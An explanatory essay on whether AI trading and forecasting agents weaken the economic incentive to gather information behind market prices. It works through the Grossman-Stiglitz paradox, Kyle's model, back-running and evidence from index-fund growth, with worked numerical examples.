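# Whether AI trading and forecasting agents remove the incentive to produce information

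## How trading pays for information, and who reads the prices

Financial markets move money and risk between people, and the prices they produce are useful to many people who never trade, because they summarize what traders have learned about companies, harvests, interest rates or elections. Gathering this information costs money, and traders recover much of that money through arbitrage, which in its broad sense means trading to profit from a price that is out of line with other prices or with available information. Such trades help correct the price, and algorithmic trading, in which a computer program decides when and how to place orders, has made the correction much faster. AI trading agents, systems built on a learned model that gather data, decide and trade with delegated authority, could make it faster still. If they corrected every price immediately, gathering information might no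 longer be profitable, and prices might then contain less of it. The same concern applies to forecasting agents, AI systems that produce probabilities for future events, whether or not they trade on them.

### How an analyst recovers her costs

A hypothetical analyst follows a heat-pump maker whose shares trade at $50. She visits the firm that supplies its compressors, sees a third shift at work and a yard full of crates bound for the heat-pump maker, and concludes that orders are well above what investors expect. She now has a private signal, which is a fact or estimate that one trader has and the public record does not contain. She estimates that the shares are worth $54. The trip, her salary and part of the cost of earlier visits that turned up nothing total $60,000.

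She buys 40,000 shares in small lots over a week. Her buying pushes the price from $50 to $52, and she pays $51 on average. Six weeks later the company reports its quarterly results, the price rises to $54, and her shares are worth $120,000 more than she paid. Economists use the term information rent for a trading profit that repays the cost of finding something out. Her profit is twice that cost, and she would still have covered the cost at any average purchase price up to $52.50.

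For this to work, somebody has to sell to her below $54, and the price has to rise slowly. Both depend on noise trading, which is buying and selling for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, such as selling shares to pay for a house or investing a monthly pension contribution. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy from and sell to anyone, watch the stream of buy and sell orders, called the order flow. They know that some of it comes from informed traders, who have paid to learn something about the asset's value, so they raise the price a little whenever buying outweighs selling. The analyst buys in small lots because market makers cannot tell those orders from a pension saver's.

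Market makers lose money to the analyst and recover it from noise traders, whose buying pushes up the price they pay. On average, noise traders therefore pay for the research. Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information*, used this to estimate how much informed traders in US shares earn. They multiplied each small price change by the net buying that came with it and added up the products. The sum should measure only noise traders' losses, because informed traders spread their orders smoothly and so contribute almost nothing to the minute-by-minute fluctuations. For 2003 to 2024, it comes to about $13,700 per stock per day, or $3.5 million a year for the average stock, and it more than triples on days when a company announces earnings.

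Across the whole market that is 0.04% of the value of all shares. Investors pay active fund managers about 0.50% a year in fees to look for better returns (0.67% in an older estimate for 1980 to 2006), and Kadan and Manela call the gap a puzzle. Their method assumes that competition leaves market makers with no profit. If market makers do make a profit, informed traders earn even less. Perhaps fund managers sell their clients something besides information. The trading profit that supports research on shares still looks small, so a loss would not have to be enormous to matter.

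Now suppose that the analyst's first order had moved the price straight to $54. She would have bought nothing below its value and would have lost $60,000. If prices were expected to reveal all research immediately, neither she nor anyone else would pay for it, and prices would reflect only information that people can get for free.

A market in which nobody investigates isn't stable either. The first person to visit the supplier can trade on what she learns without competition and make a good profit, so somebody goes, and the price again reveals what she found. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this cycle formally, with noise that keeps prices imperfect enough for some research to be profitable. Grossman and Stiglitz saw a "fundamental conflict" between spreading information efficiently and rewarding those who acquire it.

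### Efficient prices and informative prices

Much of the argument about AI and markets confuses two properties of a price. Price efficiency is how quickly and fully a price reflects information that somebody already has. Price informativeness is how well a price predicts the asset's eventual value, which also depends on how much information people have uncovered.

If the analyst had done no research, the price of $50 would have been perfectly efficient, because it would have reflected everything anyone knew, but it would still have been $4 too low. Halfway through her week of buying, the price was $51, which was closer to the true value but inefficient, because she had information that it did not yet fully reflect.

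*Information Leakage and Market Efficiency* (Brunnermeier, 2005) gives exact definitions of informativeness and efficiency. Informativeness is 1/Var(*v* | public information), where *v* is the eventual value of the share and public information includes past prices. It is higher when outsiders are less uncertain about *v*. Efficiency is 1/Var(E[*v* | pooled information] | public information), which replaces *v* with the best estimate anyone could make by pooling every trader's private knowledge. If nobody has any private knowledge, that estimate is already public, so its variance is zero and efficiency is at its maximum, however bad the estimate is.

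He also proved that a leak can raise informativeness while lowering efficiency. In his example, a company leaks a hint about its next announcement to one trader, while other traders hold separate pieces of information about its long-run prospects. The favoured trader trades on the hint, so the price before the announcement predicts the share's value better than it would have without the leak. Efficiency falls because the price absorbs only part of what the leak adds to traders' combined knowledge, and because the favoured trader crowds out some of the trading by those who study the long run. After the announcement, both measures are lower than they would have been without the leak, because the price now carries less information about the long run.

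The fear about AI is that prices will become more efficient but less informative, as programs match prices to existing knowledge ever faster, investigation pays less, and people find out less. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, reported a pattern of this kind in US shares. The usual tests of efficiency cannot detect it, because they check for arbitrage opportunities, such as predictable patterns in successive price changes, and these can be absent even when prices contain no information. Stiglitz (2014), in *Tapping the Brakes*, noted that studies favourable to high-frequency trading (very fast algorithmic trading with short holding periods) had shown only that fast traders remove some of these opportunities.

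A better test is how much of the variation in companies' later cash flows can be forecast from current share prices, which Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013) measured in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* They found that at horizons of three to five years this proportion had risen since 1960, mostly among growth firms and firms with more institutional owners, more share turnover or traded options. So prices did not, on the whole, become less informative during decades of cheaper computing. But the data end well before AI agents began to trade, and an average over fifty years could hide considerable variation.

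### Learning early and finding out

Whether losing research would hurt anyone besides the researchers depends on what they were researching. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will eventually find out, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as the properties of a new alloy.

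Stiglitz uses an example to show how foreknowledge can be valuable to its owner without benefiting society. Two people share one umbrella, and there is an even chance of rain. If neither knows more than the odds, the umbrella's price reflects them, one person ends up with it, and both do equally well on average. If one of them learns the weather in advance, he takes the umbrella only when it is going to rain, so he always wins. There is still only one umbrella, so one person still gets wet when it rains, and if the forecast cost anything, the two together are worse off. The paradox arises here too if the other person realises that his neighbour knows the weather. Any bid for the umbrella then gives the forecast away, so the advantage disappears and nobody would pay for the forecast in the first place.

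In Hirshleifer's example, everyone holds claims to 200 units of corn next year if one state of the world comes about and 80 units if the other does. A person who secretly learns that the better state is coming sells his 80 claims on the worse state at the going price and buys 133 more claims on the better one. If everyone learns it together, claims on the worse state become worthless, nobody can sell them, and each person eats what he would have eaten anyway. So the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news, even though each member would pay to learn it privately.

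The result is weaker when people can use the news to change what they plant or build, because public foreknowledge then has real value. Secret foreknowledge may still have none. In Hirshleifer's example, the informed man keeps investing for a state of the world he knows will not come, because he can sell the output in advance at the old prices. But once he has placed his bets, he gains by spreading the news, so trading profit pays people to publish as well as to investigate.

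The problem also partly applies to discovery. An inventor can also speculate on how the invention will change prices, as Eli Whitney might have done with cotton and land after building his cotton gin. Hirshleifer left open whether such profits are more or less than society should want to pay. This helps explain why policy proposals take opposite approaches. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025) list both taxes on trading, meant to curb speculation, and subsidies for acquiring information as a public good.

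The analyst's visit mostly produced foreknowledge, since the company was going to report those orders in six weeks. If AI traders made such visits unprofitable, the share price would be wrong for six weeks longer, which would matter only if somebody used it to make a decision in the meantime. Suppose instead she had noticed that the compressor seals crack in frost, which neither firm knew. No earnings report would have disclosed that until the pumps began to fail.

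### Those who read prices without trading

The people who make such decisions are often not traders. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) lists company managers, lenders and other providers of capital, credit-rating agencies, regulators, employees and customers. A manager can learn about her own company from its share price as long as outsiders know something she doesn't, such as a rival's plans or the state of demand. If she announces a takeover and the share price falls, she may conclude that investors have spotted a flaw, and call it off. Many managers' pay also depends on the share price, so they have a reason to care about it even when they learn nothing from it.

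Regulators follow the prices of bank securities closely. Yadav (2015), in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets*, says that regulation relies throughout on prices as a proxy for how well investors allocate capital. Central banks use bond prices to gauge what investors expect of inflation and interest rates. Automated monitors also watch prices and raise an alarm when prices move sharply.

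People who read prices don't pay the analysts whose research informs them. Once a trade has taken place, its price is public or soon will be, and any number of people can use it without using it up. An exchange can charge for a fast data feed, but it keeps the money. These readers therefore depend on research they neither commission nor fund. They would have trouble noticing if it stopped, because prices would still be quoted to two decimals.

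An accurate price can still be useless to decision-makers. Bond and colleagues distinguish a price that forecasts a firm's value from one that reveals what a decision-maker needs to know, and they cite a model by James Dow and Gary Gorton in which a price can be a perfect forecast and contain nothing managers can use. In one of the model's two possible outcomes, traders gather no information, and managers don't invest because an unexamined project loses money on average. The share price correctly reflects that no investment will happen, so it remains accurate even though some good projects never get built.

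### Four views of what AI will do

Economists hold four main views on whether AI would cut off this free supply. The first, which follows from Grossman and Stiglitz, is that the loss of incentive limits itself, because investigation becomes profitable again when prices carry less information. The second, more pessimistic view, which Stiglitz's later paper supports, is that trading programs read the order flow and take the profit of those who investigated, so research shrinks even as prices adjust faster. The third is that AI mainly changes which information prices carry, adding whatever machines can gather at low cost and perhaps losing what still takes a visit to the supplier. The fourth is that the greater danger lies in AI trading that is correlated or that nobody can interpret. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) raises this concern, warning that copies of one agent may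 make the same mistakes at the same time, so that the errors no longer cancel out.

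## The view that the loss of incentive limits itself

If AI agents made prices so accurate that research such as visiting suppliers was no longer profitable, some analysts would stop doing it. Prices would then stray further from value until research became profitable again. On this view, arbitrage can shrink the research industry, perhaps by a lot, but can't eliminate it.

The argument assumes little about people except that they do research when it is profitable and stop when it isn't. It also applies to AI agents, because whoever pays for their data and computing would stop if prices revealed every finding.

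### The model step by step

Grossman and Stiglitz worked this out in a market with two assets. One is safe and, for simplicity, pays no interest. The other is a share that will pay *v* = θ + ε. Traders can learn θ through research, at a cost of *c*, but nobody can learn ε in advance. In the heat-pump example, θ would be the orders. θ and ε are independent and normally distributed, and *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. When *n* is large, research removes most of the uncertainty about *v*.

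All traders are alike until they decide whether to pay *c*. They have constant absolute risk aversion, measured by *a*, which means that the amount a trader would pay to avoid a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. Each trader buys a number of shares equal to her expected gain per share, divided by *a* times the variance of the share's value given what she knows. At a price *P*, an informed trader holds (θ − *P*)/(*a* Var(ε)) shares. An uninformed trader can learn only from the price, and holds (E[*v* | *P*] − *P*)/(*a* Var(*v* | *P*)).

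A fraction *q* of traders pays for research. When they learn that θ is high, they buy, and the price rises. The other traders know this and could work out θ from the price if nothing else moved it. But the number of shares available per trader, *x*, is random, and uninformed traders cannot observe it. This randomness has the same effect as noise trading, because a low price may mean that θ is low or only that many households are selling.

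How well can an uninformed trader tell these apart? If θ rises by 1, the informed traders together want *q*/(*a* Var(ε)) more shares per head of the market, and a fall in supply of the same size would have moved the price in the same way. So what she can recover from the price is θ with an error of (*a* Var(ε)/*q*) times the surprise in supply. The error is smaller when more traders are informed or when they trade more boldly. Let *m* be the variance of this error relative to the variance of θ:

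*m* = (*a* Var(ε)/*q*)² × Var(*x*)/Var(θ)

The squared correlation between the price and θ is then 1/(1 + *m*). Here it measures how informative the price is, from 0, when the price contains no information about θ, to 1, when it reveals θ completely.

The last step is to work out what research is worth. An informed trader still faces the variance of ε. An uninformed trader faces that and whatever part of θ the price leaves open, which makes her variance larger by a factor of 1 + *n*(1 − informativeness). Grossman and Stiglitz compared the two traders' expected utilities, and their result implies that knowing θ is worth

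(1/2*a*) × ln[1 + *n*(1 − informativeness)]

before subtracting its cost. If this exceeds *c*, more people take up research, and if it is less than *c*, some give up. They stop moving when the two are equal, which gives

informativeness = 1 − (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*

Besides *q*, this formula contains only risk aversion and the cost and quality of research, not the number of researchers or the amount of noise. *q* adjusts until the formula holds.

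### What happens when research gets cheaper

Suppose *a* = 1, θ and ε each have a variance of 1, and supply has a standard deviation of 0.2. If research costs 0.2, about 20% of traders pay for it and informativeness is 0.51. If 40% paid instead, informativeness would be 0.80 and knowing θ would be worth only 0.09, less than half the cost of the research, so some would stop paying. If only 10% paid, informativeness would be 0.20 and knowing θ would be worth 0.29, so more traders would pay.

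The same calculation for other costs gives these results:

| Cost of research (*c*) | Share of traders informed (*q*) | Informativeness | Total spending (*q* × *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.028 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.041 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.010 |

Cheaper research makes prices more informative, but total spending on research can fall at the same time. When the cost falls from 0.2 to 0.05, spending drops from 0.041 to 0.029 even though the price becomes much more informative, so a shrinking research budget is poor evidence that prices contain less information. Once the cost is below about 0.019, everybody pays it and the formula no longer applies. Informativeness then stays at 0.96, because noise still moves the price a little.

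AI might also improve research without making it cheaper. If the cost stays at 0.2 and the total variance at 2, but research uncovers nine tenths of that variance instead of half, informativeness rises to 0.95 while the informed share falls from 20% to 12%. Better-informed traders take larger positions, so the price reveals more of what they know even though there are fewer of them. Counting analysts is therefore not a reliable test either.

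Noise has the most surprising effect. With the cost at 0.2, halving the standard deviation of supply halves the informed share to 10% and leaves informativeness at 0.51. Researchers earn less when there is less noise to hide their trades, so some leave, until the price is only as informative as it was before. If AI advisers talked households out of half of their pointless trading, the households would save money and half of the researchers would leave, but prices would be just as informative.

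### When there is no noise at all

If supply doesn't vary at all, the paradox returns and the market has no equilibrium. When some traders pay to learn θ, each of them could stop paying and read it off the price. When none do, knowing θ is worth 0.35, well above the cost of 0.2, so some would start paying.

The equilibrium fails to exist only when noise is exactly zero. With a tiny amount of noise it exists, and informativeness is still 0.51. A market can therefore get very close to zero noise without prices becoming any less informative, which is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a forecast.

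Grossman and Stiglitz themselves raise two reservations. As noise shrinks, so does trading, because almost everyone has the same beliefs. Since running a market costs money, the market may close for lack of business before the noise is gone.

New markets can also remove noise. If traders can buy a second security that pays 1 when *v* turns out above average and nothing otherwise, uninformed traders see two prices and can work out both unknowns, θ and the supply of shares. The equilibrium then disappears. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that competitive markets depend on their number being limited, and that the cost of trading limits it. AI agents could make it very cheap to open and run new markets, which makes this reservation more interesting now than it was in 1980. The argument requires the new market to have no noise of its own, so it would not apply to a betting market full of people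 backing their favourite team.

Other economists have found ways to keep research profitable even with no noise. In the argument above, each researcher assumes that the price would reveal just as much if she stopped. That is reasonable for one trader among thousands, but it's wrong for the only analyst who visited the compressor factory, because if she hadn't gone there would have been nothing in the price to read. Jackson (1991), in *Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information*, modelled traders who know that they affect the price, and showed that costly research and fully revealing prices can then exist together. (Kyle's model of 1985, in which an informed trader hides her orders among noise trades, also starts from traders who move prices.)

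Ten years before Jackson, Milgrom (1981) resolved the paradox in *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding* with a model of bidding. People can buy information before they bid, and the resulting price is fully revealing. A bidder has to choose her bid before there is a price to learn from, so information can help her even if the price later reveals it.

A more recent answer concerns risk aversion. Constant absolute risk aversion simplifies the algebra but is not very realistic, since it implies that a billionaire and a student would pay the same to avoid a $1,000 gamble. Economists more often assume constant relative risk aversion, under which a person's willingness to take a gamble depends on its size relative to their wealth. Breugem (2026) found in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* that, under this assumption, research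 can be profitable even without noise traders.

In his model a share pays either 1 or 0, and at least three groups of traders each have an independent clue about which it will be. The correct way to pool independent clues is to add their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a 1 to the probability of a 0). Under constant absolute risk aversion, a trader's order is proportional to the gap between her own log-odds and those implied by the price. The log-odds implied by the price are then the average of all the traders' log-odds, so anybody can recover the total from the price. With logarithmic utility, a standard case of constant relative risk aversion, the price is the average of the traders' probabilities instead.

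Suppose that two groups each have a clue pointing to a probability of 88% and a third has a clue pointing to 12%. The third clue cancels one of the others, so the pooled evidence supports 88%, but the price is the average of the three probabilities, 63%. Three clues that each point to 63% would give the same price, but together they would support 83%. Somebody who sees only the price cannot tell these cases apart, so another clue is still worth having.

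That example leaves out what traders learn from the price itself. Breugem included this learning in a numerical solution with three groups of traders and a relative risk aversion of 0.5, and the price still failed to account for about 9% of the variation in the pooled evidence. The loss can be much larger when the boldest traders are also the worst informed, because their orders have the same effect as noise.

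Breugem's result has limits. His model has a second equilibrium, in which the price reveals everything and nobody trades. He argues that markets would end up in the first, because it is what remains as noise shrinks towards zero, but he assumes rather than proves the continuity this argument needs. The gap also shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of groups, so with hundreds of independent researchers, little would be left to earn. The work by Milgrom, Jackson and Breugem mainly shows that the paradox comes from particular modelling choices. It doesn't establish that real research would pay well in a market without noise, and real markets have plenty of noise.

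### What the argument takes for granted

AI reduces the cost of some kinds of research much more than others. A language model makes it much cheaper to read ten thousand company reports but hardly any cheaper to visit a factory. The model above leaves out this difference because it has only one fact to learn and one cost of learning it. If AI reduced the cost of every kind of research equally, the table above would fully describe the effect, and the outlook would be good. Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, make a roughly similar optimistic argument, that cheap AI lets more traders find the best available model of prices and so makes it increasingly hard for inefficient traders to profit. But in their main argument, all traders start from the same data, and AI reduces the cost of interpreting it. *The opposing informational effects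 of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) shows that better analysis of public records can even displace private observations from prices.

Shimao's paper also offers support for the self-limiting view, because spending on trading AI appears to weaken the incentive to spend more. In his basic model, the value of extra computing power to a trader is the information it adds about the payoff, beyond what she already gets from the price and her own clue, divided by her risk aversion. This is the 1980 formula for the value of research, applied to computing. He then simulated markets in which neural networks learned from past prices and traded, and measured what a trader gained by upgrading from a small network to a large one. The gain fell by 44% as other traders adopted the large network.

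The model also assumes free entry, and the share *q* can take any value, so researchers can leave a few at a time. Many companies have too few researchers for that. Kadan and Manela estimated that informed traders gain an average of $3.5 million a year per stock, but the median of their daily estimates is about $1 million a year, and a quarter are below $300,000, which might pay for one or two analysts. If noise in such a stock fell by half, its only analyst might leave, and the price would then contain nothing that takes work to find out. So the self-correction should work better for large companies than for small ones.

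Entry may also be difficult if research depends on expensive AI systems. A few large firms may then do most of the research, and large firms trade cautiously because their own orders move prices against them. Xiong, Yang and Zheng studied mergers between active investors in *Institutional Ownership Concentration and Informational Efficiency* and found that when ownership becomes more concentrated, active investors trade more cautiously and less information reaches prices. The 1980 model also describes where the market settles but not how long it takes to get there. An analyst who retrains as a teacher won't necessarily return when profits recover, and her contacts at the compressor factory may have left their jobs.

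Fund fees raise a further doubt. With free entry, the profit from research should roughly match what people spend on it, but Kadan and Manela were puzzled to find that clients pay active managers more than ten times what informed trading can bring in. If that continues, trading profits can't be what decides how much research gets done. Research might then survive a fall in profits, but higher profits might also do little to bring researchers back.

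The potential profits from informed trading, as a share of the market's value, were stable between 2003 and 2024, apart from spikes in turbulent periods. Trading became far more automated in those years, so automation did not, on the whole, eliminate these potential profits. But the estimate measures noise traders' losses, and it doesn't show whether that money went to the people who had done the research.

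Some direct evidence suggests that investors research companies whose prices look wrong, as the argument requires. Fischer, Heinle and colleagues modelled investors who use past prices to decide which companies to research in their limited time. They predicted that larger unexplained price movements would draw more research, and records of what investors looked up on Bloomberg terminals and in EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings, supported this. It is less clear that investors would notice a wrong price without unusual movements, such as the heat-pump maker's at $50.

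Even a complete correction would restore only the informativeness of prices, which would not necessarily make people better off. *The Social Value of Asymmetric Information Revisited* (He, Shi and Tolotti, 2019) describes the 1980 model as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each trader gains by becoming informed, yet traders as a group do better if nobody is informed than if everybody is. In the paper's own version, spending more raises the chance of learning θ but doesn't guarantee it, and prices can then sometimes become more informative without making traders worse off. Both versions count only the welfare of traders, not that of company managers or regulators who rely on the price.

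### Index funds as a test

No one has yet observed AI agents driving researchers out of a market and measured how many returned. Index funds provide the closest test so far. An index fund holds all the shares in an index and does no research on them, so each investor who moves to one from an active fund reduces the funding for research. According to industry data in *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks* (2026), index funds' share of all fund assets rose from 28% in January 2016 to 53% in January 2026. If the self-limiting view is right, the remaining active investors should have made up for the lost research.

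*On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2022) adds index funds to Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model, so that an investor can buy the index, trade actively without research, or trade actively and pay for research. When index funds become cheaper in this model, more people choose them and total research falls. Prices stay as informative as before, because if they became less informative, research would become profitable again for the remaining active investors.

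To test this, Coles and colleagues used shares that moved between two stock indexes, the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000. When a share drops from the bottom of the first to the top of the second, index funds' ownership rises by about 2% of the company's value, and active owners' falls by about as much. After these increases in passive ownership, Google searches about the company fell by 3.8%, views of its filings on EDGAR fell by 14.1%, and analysts' reports fell by 10.8%. Yet the informativeness of its share price didn't change on any of several measures, and the researchers say their tests were powerful enough to detect an effect.

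This is good evidence about small shifts in single stocks, but weaker evidence about the market as a whole. Coles and colleagues point out that index funds' ownership of the average US stock grew from 2% to over 11% between 2007 and 2016, while the average variance ratio stayed the same. But the variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods, tests efficiency, not informativeness.

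Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, found that the replacement was incomplete. They measured how aggressively investors trade by their elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which an investor increases her holding when the price falls by 1%, and is zero for an index fund. They used the portfolios of US institutions to estimate how each investor's elasticity responds to everyone else's. Because the same investor faces different competitors in different stocks, they could separate her own habits from her reaction to others.

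Haddad and colleagues found that if the elasticity of the whole market for a stock falls by 1, an individual investor raises her own by about 3. This strong reaction fills only part of the gap, because each investor is reacting to a total that already includes everybody else's reaction. In the simplest case, where all active investors are alike and make up a share *s* of the market, a 1% fall in *s* lowers market elasticity by 1/(1 + 3*s*)%. With two thirds of investors active, that is a third of a percent. The estimate from the full data is about the same. Active investing fell by 32% over twenty years, which on their estimate made demand for individual stocks 11% less elastic. If other investors had not reacted, demand would have become 32% less elastic.

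An investor can react strongly to prices without knowing anything new, so elastic demand does not guarantee informative prices. Still, in many models less elastic demand means less informative prices, and Haddad and colleagues confirmed in comparisons across stocks that the two go together. Index funds explain only part of the change in elasticity, because active investors' underlying elasticity also changed for other reasons, rising until 2007 and then declining.

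A more direct measure, how far share prices anticipate companies' earnings announcements, also points to a loss. In *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, Sammon (2025) found using several research designs that thirty years of growth in passive ownership had reduced the information in prices before announcements by about a quarter of its average level. In Hirshleifer's terms this is mostly lost foreknowledge, since the announcement reveals the earnings anyway, so it may have harmed society less than the size of the fall suggests.

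Buss and Sundaresan, in *More Risk, More Information*, reach the opposite conclusion about passive ownership. They argue that it makes capital cheaper for companies, which then invest in riskier projects. The companies' cash flows become more volatile, so active investors have more to gain from research and do more of it. In the 1980 model, the added volatility would be like a higher variance of θ. If they are right, some of the replacement comes from a change in the companies, which AI trading wouldn't necessarily cause.

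The evidence fits a partial correction better than a complete one. The finding of no change comes from small shifts in single stocks, while the two studies that cover two or three decades of growth in indexing both find some loss. If AI agents drove out researchers the way index funds have, a reasonable guess is that other investors would make up for about two thirds of the effect.

An investor who moves to an index fund leaves her discoveries for others to make, but AI agents might not. After she moves, the supplier's yard is still full of crates, and the next visitor can still buy the heat-pump maker's shares at around $50. If an AI agent worked out from the analyst's first few orders what she had seen, and bought the rest of the shares itself, the next visitor would find the shares at $54 and earn nothing. This can't happen in the 1980 model, because traders submit their orders together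 at a single price, so an informed trader has bought everything she wants before anyone can learn from her order.

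## The view that AI traders take the profit of those who investigate

Stiglitz argued in 2014 that trading programs were already profiting from other people's research, much like the AI agent in the heat-pump example. Algorithms can profit by extracting information from patterns of trades, but some of that profit comes from people who spent money studying the real economy. He called this "stealing the information rents". If research earns less, people do less of it, and prices then reflect the economy less well even though they adjust faster.

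He saw little value in the faster adjustment itself, because nobody decides whether to build a steel mill based on price movements within a nanosecond. At that speed, traders only divide a fixed sum among themselves, and because they have to pay for equipment, they lose money as a group.

Stiglitz made this argument in words. It does not establish how much of the profit an imitator can take or how far research would fall as a result. Most attempts to answer those questions build on the model Kyle published in 1985.

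### How one informed trader makes money

In the one-period version of Kyle's model, a single informed trader knows what a share is worth. She and the noise traders send orders at the same time, and a market maker sees only the total. He sets one price for everybody, equal to his best estimate of the share's value given that total, so on average he breaks even.

Let *g* be the gap between the share's value and the price everyone expected, and suppose the market maker raises the price by λ for each share of net buying. If the informed trader buys *b* shares, her expected profit is *b*(*g* − λ*b*). This is largest when *b* = *g*/(2λ), half the number of shares that would move the price to the share's value. Her expected profit is then *g*²/(4λ), and its average is *s*²/(4λ), where *s* is the standard deviation of the share's value.

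Noise traders lose λσ² on average, where σ is the standard deviation of their net orders, because their own buying raises the price they pay. The market maker breaks even only if their loss equals the informed trader's profit. That gives λ = *s*/(2σ), and therefore

expected profit = *s*σ/2

or half the standard deviation of value times that of noise trading. On average her order moves the price halfway to the value, and the price removes half of the market maker's uncertainty, measured as a variance. In this sense half of her private information reaches the price. The fraction is the same however much noise there is, because she trades less when she has less noise to hide in. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) shows that the model has no other equilibrium with a different λ.

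Suppose the share's value has a standard deviation of $10 and noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The market maker then raises the price by half a cent for each share of net buying. If the share is worth $10 more than expected, the informed trader buys 1,000 shares. On average, the price rises by $5 and she makes $5,000. Her average profit across all possible values of the share is also $5,000.

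### When research stops all at once

If noise trading halves to 500 shares, the trader's expected profit halves from $5,000 to $2,500. Kyle's trader gets her information for free, but if it cost $3,000, she would no longer buy it, and the share of it that reaches the price would drop from half to nothing. The drop happens once noise trading falls below 600 shares. Until then, prices stay as informative as before, so measuring their informativeness would give no warning.

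A market with many small investigators behaves differently. Suppose the same knowledge comes in ten independent, equally important pieces. A different analyst can learn each piece for $300 and trades only on that piece. With noise trading of 1,000 shares, each analyst expects to earn $500 before the cost of research, so all ten do the research. If noise trading halves, each would earn only $250 if all ten stayed, so some leave. With fewer informed orders to fear, market makers move the price less in response to trades, which raises the profit of the analysts who remain. Six can stay, earning about $323 each (a seventh would bring this down to $299). The price then reflects 30% of the variation in value instead of 50%.

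So research declines gradually in this model, but the price's informativeness doesn't recover as it did in Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model. Because the analysts collectively know less, the price is less informative even though it still reflects half of what they know.

A sole investigator may also be able to cut back without stopping. In *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026), a trader chooses how precise her information will be, and she settles for less precision when information becomes more expensive. The sudden stop therefore applies best when only one or two people study a company and they can't do the research partially, as with a trip to a factory.

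### Back-running

In the one-period model, nobody can learn from the informed trader's order in time to use it. Real investors usually split large purchases into many small orders over hours or days, and observers can learn from each one. Back-running means inferring what an informed trader knows from her past orders and trading on it. It differs from front-running in the original sense, in which a broker illegally trades for himself before carrying out a customer's order.

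The working paper *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2016) gives a simple example of how back-running could work. An investor's program splits an order for 50,000 shares into 500 orders of 100 shares and sends one every second. Another program can recognize such a regular pattern. A back-runner can also identify the noise traders, for instance by their use of round numbers, which people favour more than computers do. It can then subtract their orders from the total order flow, which is public, to find the informed ones.

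The model has two trading periods. In the first, only the informed trader and noise traders trade. The back-runner then gets an estimate of the informed trader's order, and all of them trade in the second period. If his estimate is accurate, she can't just buy in proportion to what she knows, because he could work out exactly what she knows from her order. Her best defence is to add a random number of shares, positive or negative, to her first order. She therefore sometimes sells shares she knows are underpriced and buys them back later. With one back-runner, she does this only if the error in his estimate is smaller than about 17.5% of the standard deviation of noise trading. If the error is larger, his estimate is too inaccurate for her to need the added randomness.

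The published version, by Yang and Zhu (2020), allows any number of back-runners. The results below use its formulas and assume that back-runners see her first order perfectly, and that the standard deviation is $10 for value and 1,000 shares per period for noise trading.

| | No back-runner | One back-runner | Ten back-runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed trader's profit | $8,780 | $6,470 | $6,810 |
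| Back-runners' total profit | none | $1,850 | $560 |
| Noise traders' loss | $8,780 | $8,320 | $7,370 |
| Standard deviation of her random trades | 0 shares | 160 shares | 614 shares |
| Variation in value reflected in the first price | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Variation in value reflected in the second price | 65% | 73% | 75% |

One back-runner costs the informed trader about a quarter of her profit, even when she hides her orders as well as she can. Ten back-runners cost her slightly less than one does, because she adds much more randomness to her orders when there are ten. Only she knows how much of her order was random, so she can trade against the mistakes they make. Yang and Zhu find that, for the same reason, more accurate information about her orders can lower the back-runners' profits and raise hers when there are enough of them. However many back-runners enter, her profit stays below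 about $7,070, which is less than she would make with none.

"Stealing" is also only partly accurate. A single back-runner receives most of what the informed trader loses. When there are ten, competition leaves them very little, and about 70% of her loss goes to noise traders, who save money by trading at better prices. In both cases, the informed trader has less profit to fund research.

Back-running makes the first price less informative, because the informed trader buys more cautiously and adds random trades, but it makes the second price more informative, because the back-runner also trades on what the informed trader knows. If the amount of research were fixed, prices would take longer to become informative but would end up more so.

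The working paper also allows the amount of research to change. Before trading starts, the investor decides how much to spend on her chance of learning the share's value, and the back-runner decides how much to spend on reading her orders. When reading orders becomes cheaper, the investor spends less on research, as Stiglitz predicted, but the effect is small in the paper's numerical example. Her chance of learning the value is 74% without a back-runner and 72% with a perfectly informed one. With the back-runner, and allowing for this drop in research, the first price reflects on average 17% of the variation in value instead of 23%, while the second reflects 53% instead of 49%. The second price would become less informative only if losing a quarter of the profit from research reduced research by more than about a tenth.

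The response is small because, in the cost function Yang and Zhu chose for the example, the last few percentage points of certainty are very expensive, so giving them up saves a lot of money. If the research were instead a single trip costing $7,000, she would make it if there were no back-runners but not if there were one or ten, and neither price would then contain any information. Stiglitz's conclusion therefore depends at least as much on how readily research stops when its profit falls as on how much profit back-runners take.

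Another model gives this view more support. Draus added a high-frequency trader to a three-period version of Kyle's model and found that the informed investor does less research than she would without the fast trader, and that prices are less informative in the long term as well. Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2021) summarize this result in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*, and their own data from 18 stock markets are consistent with it.

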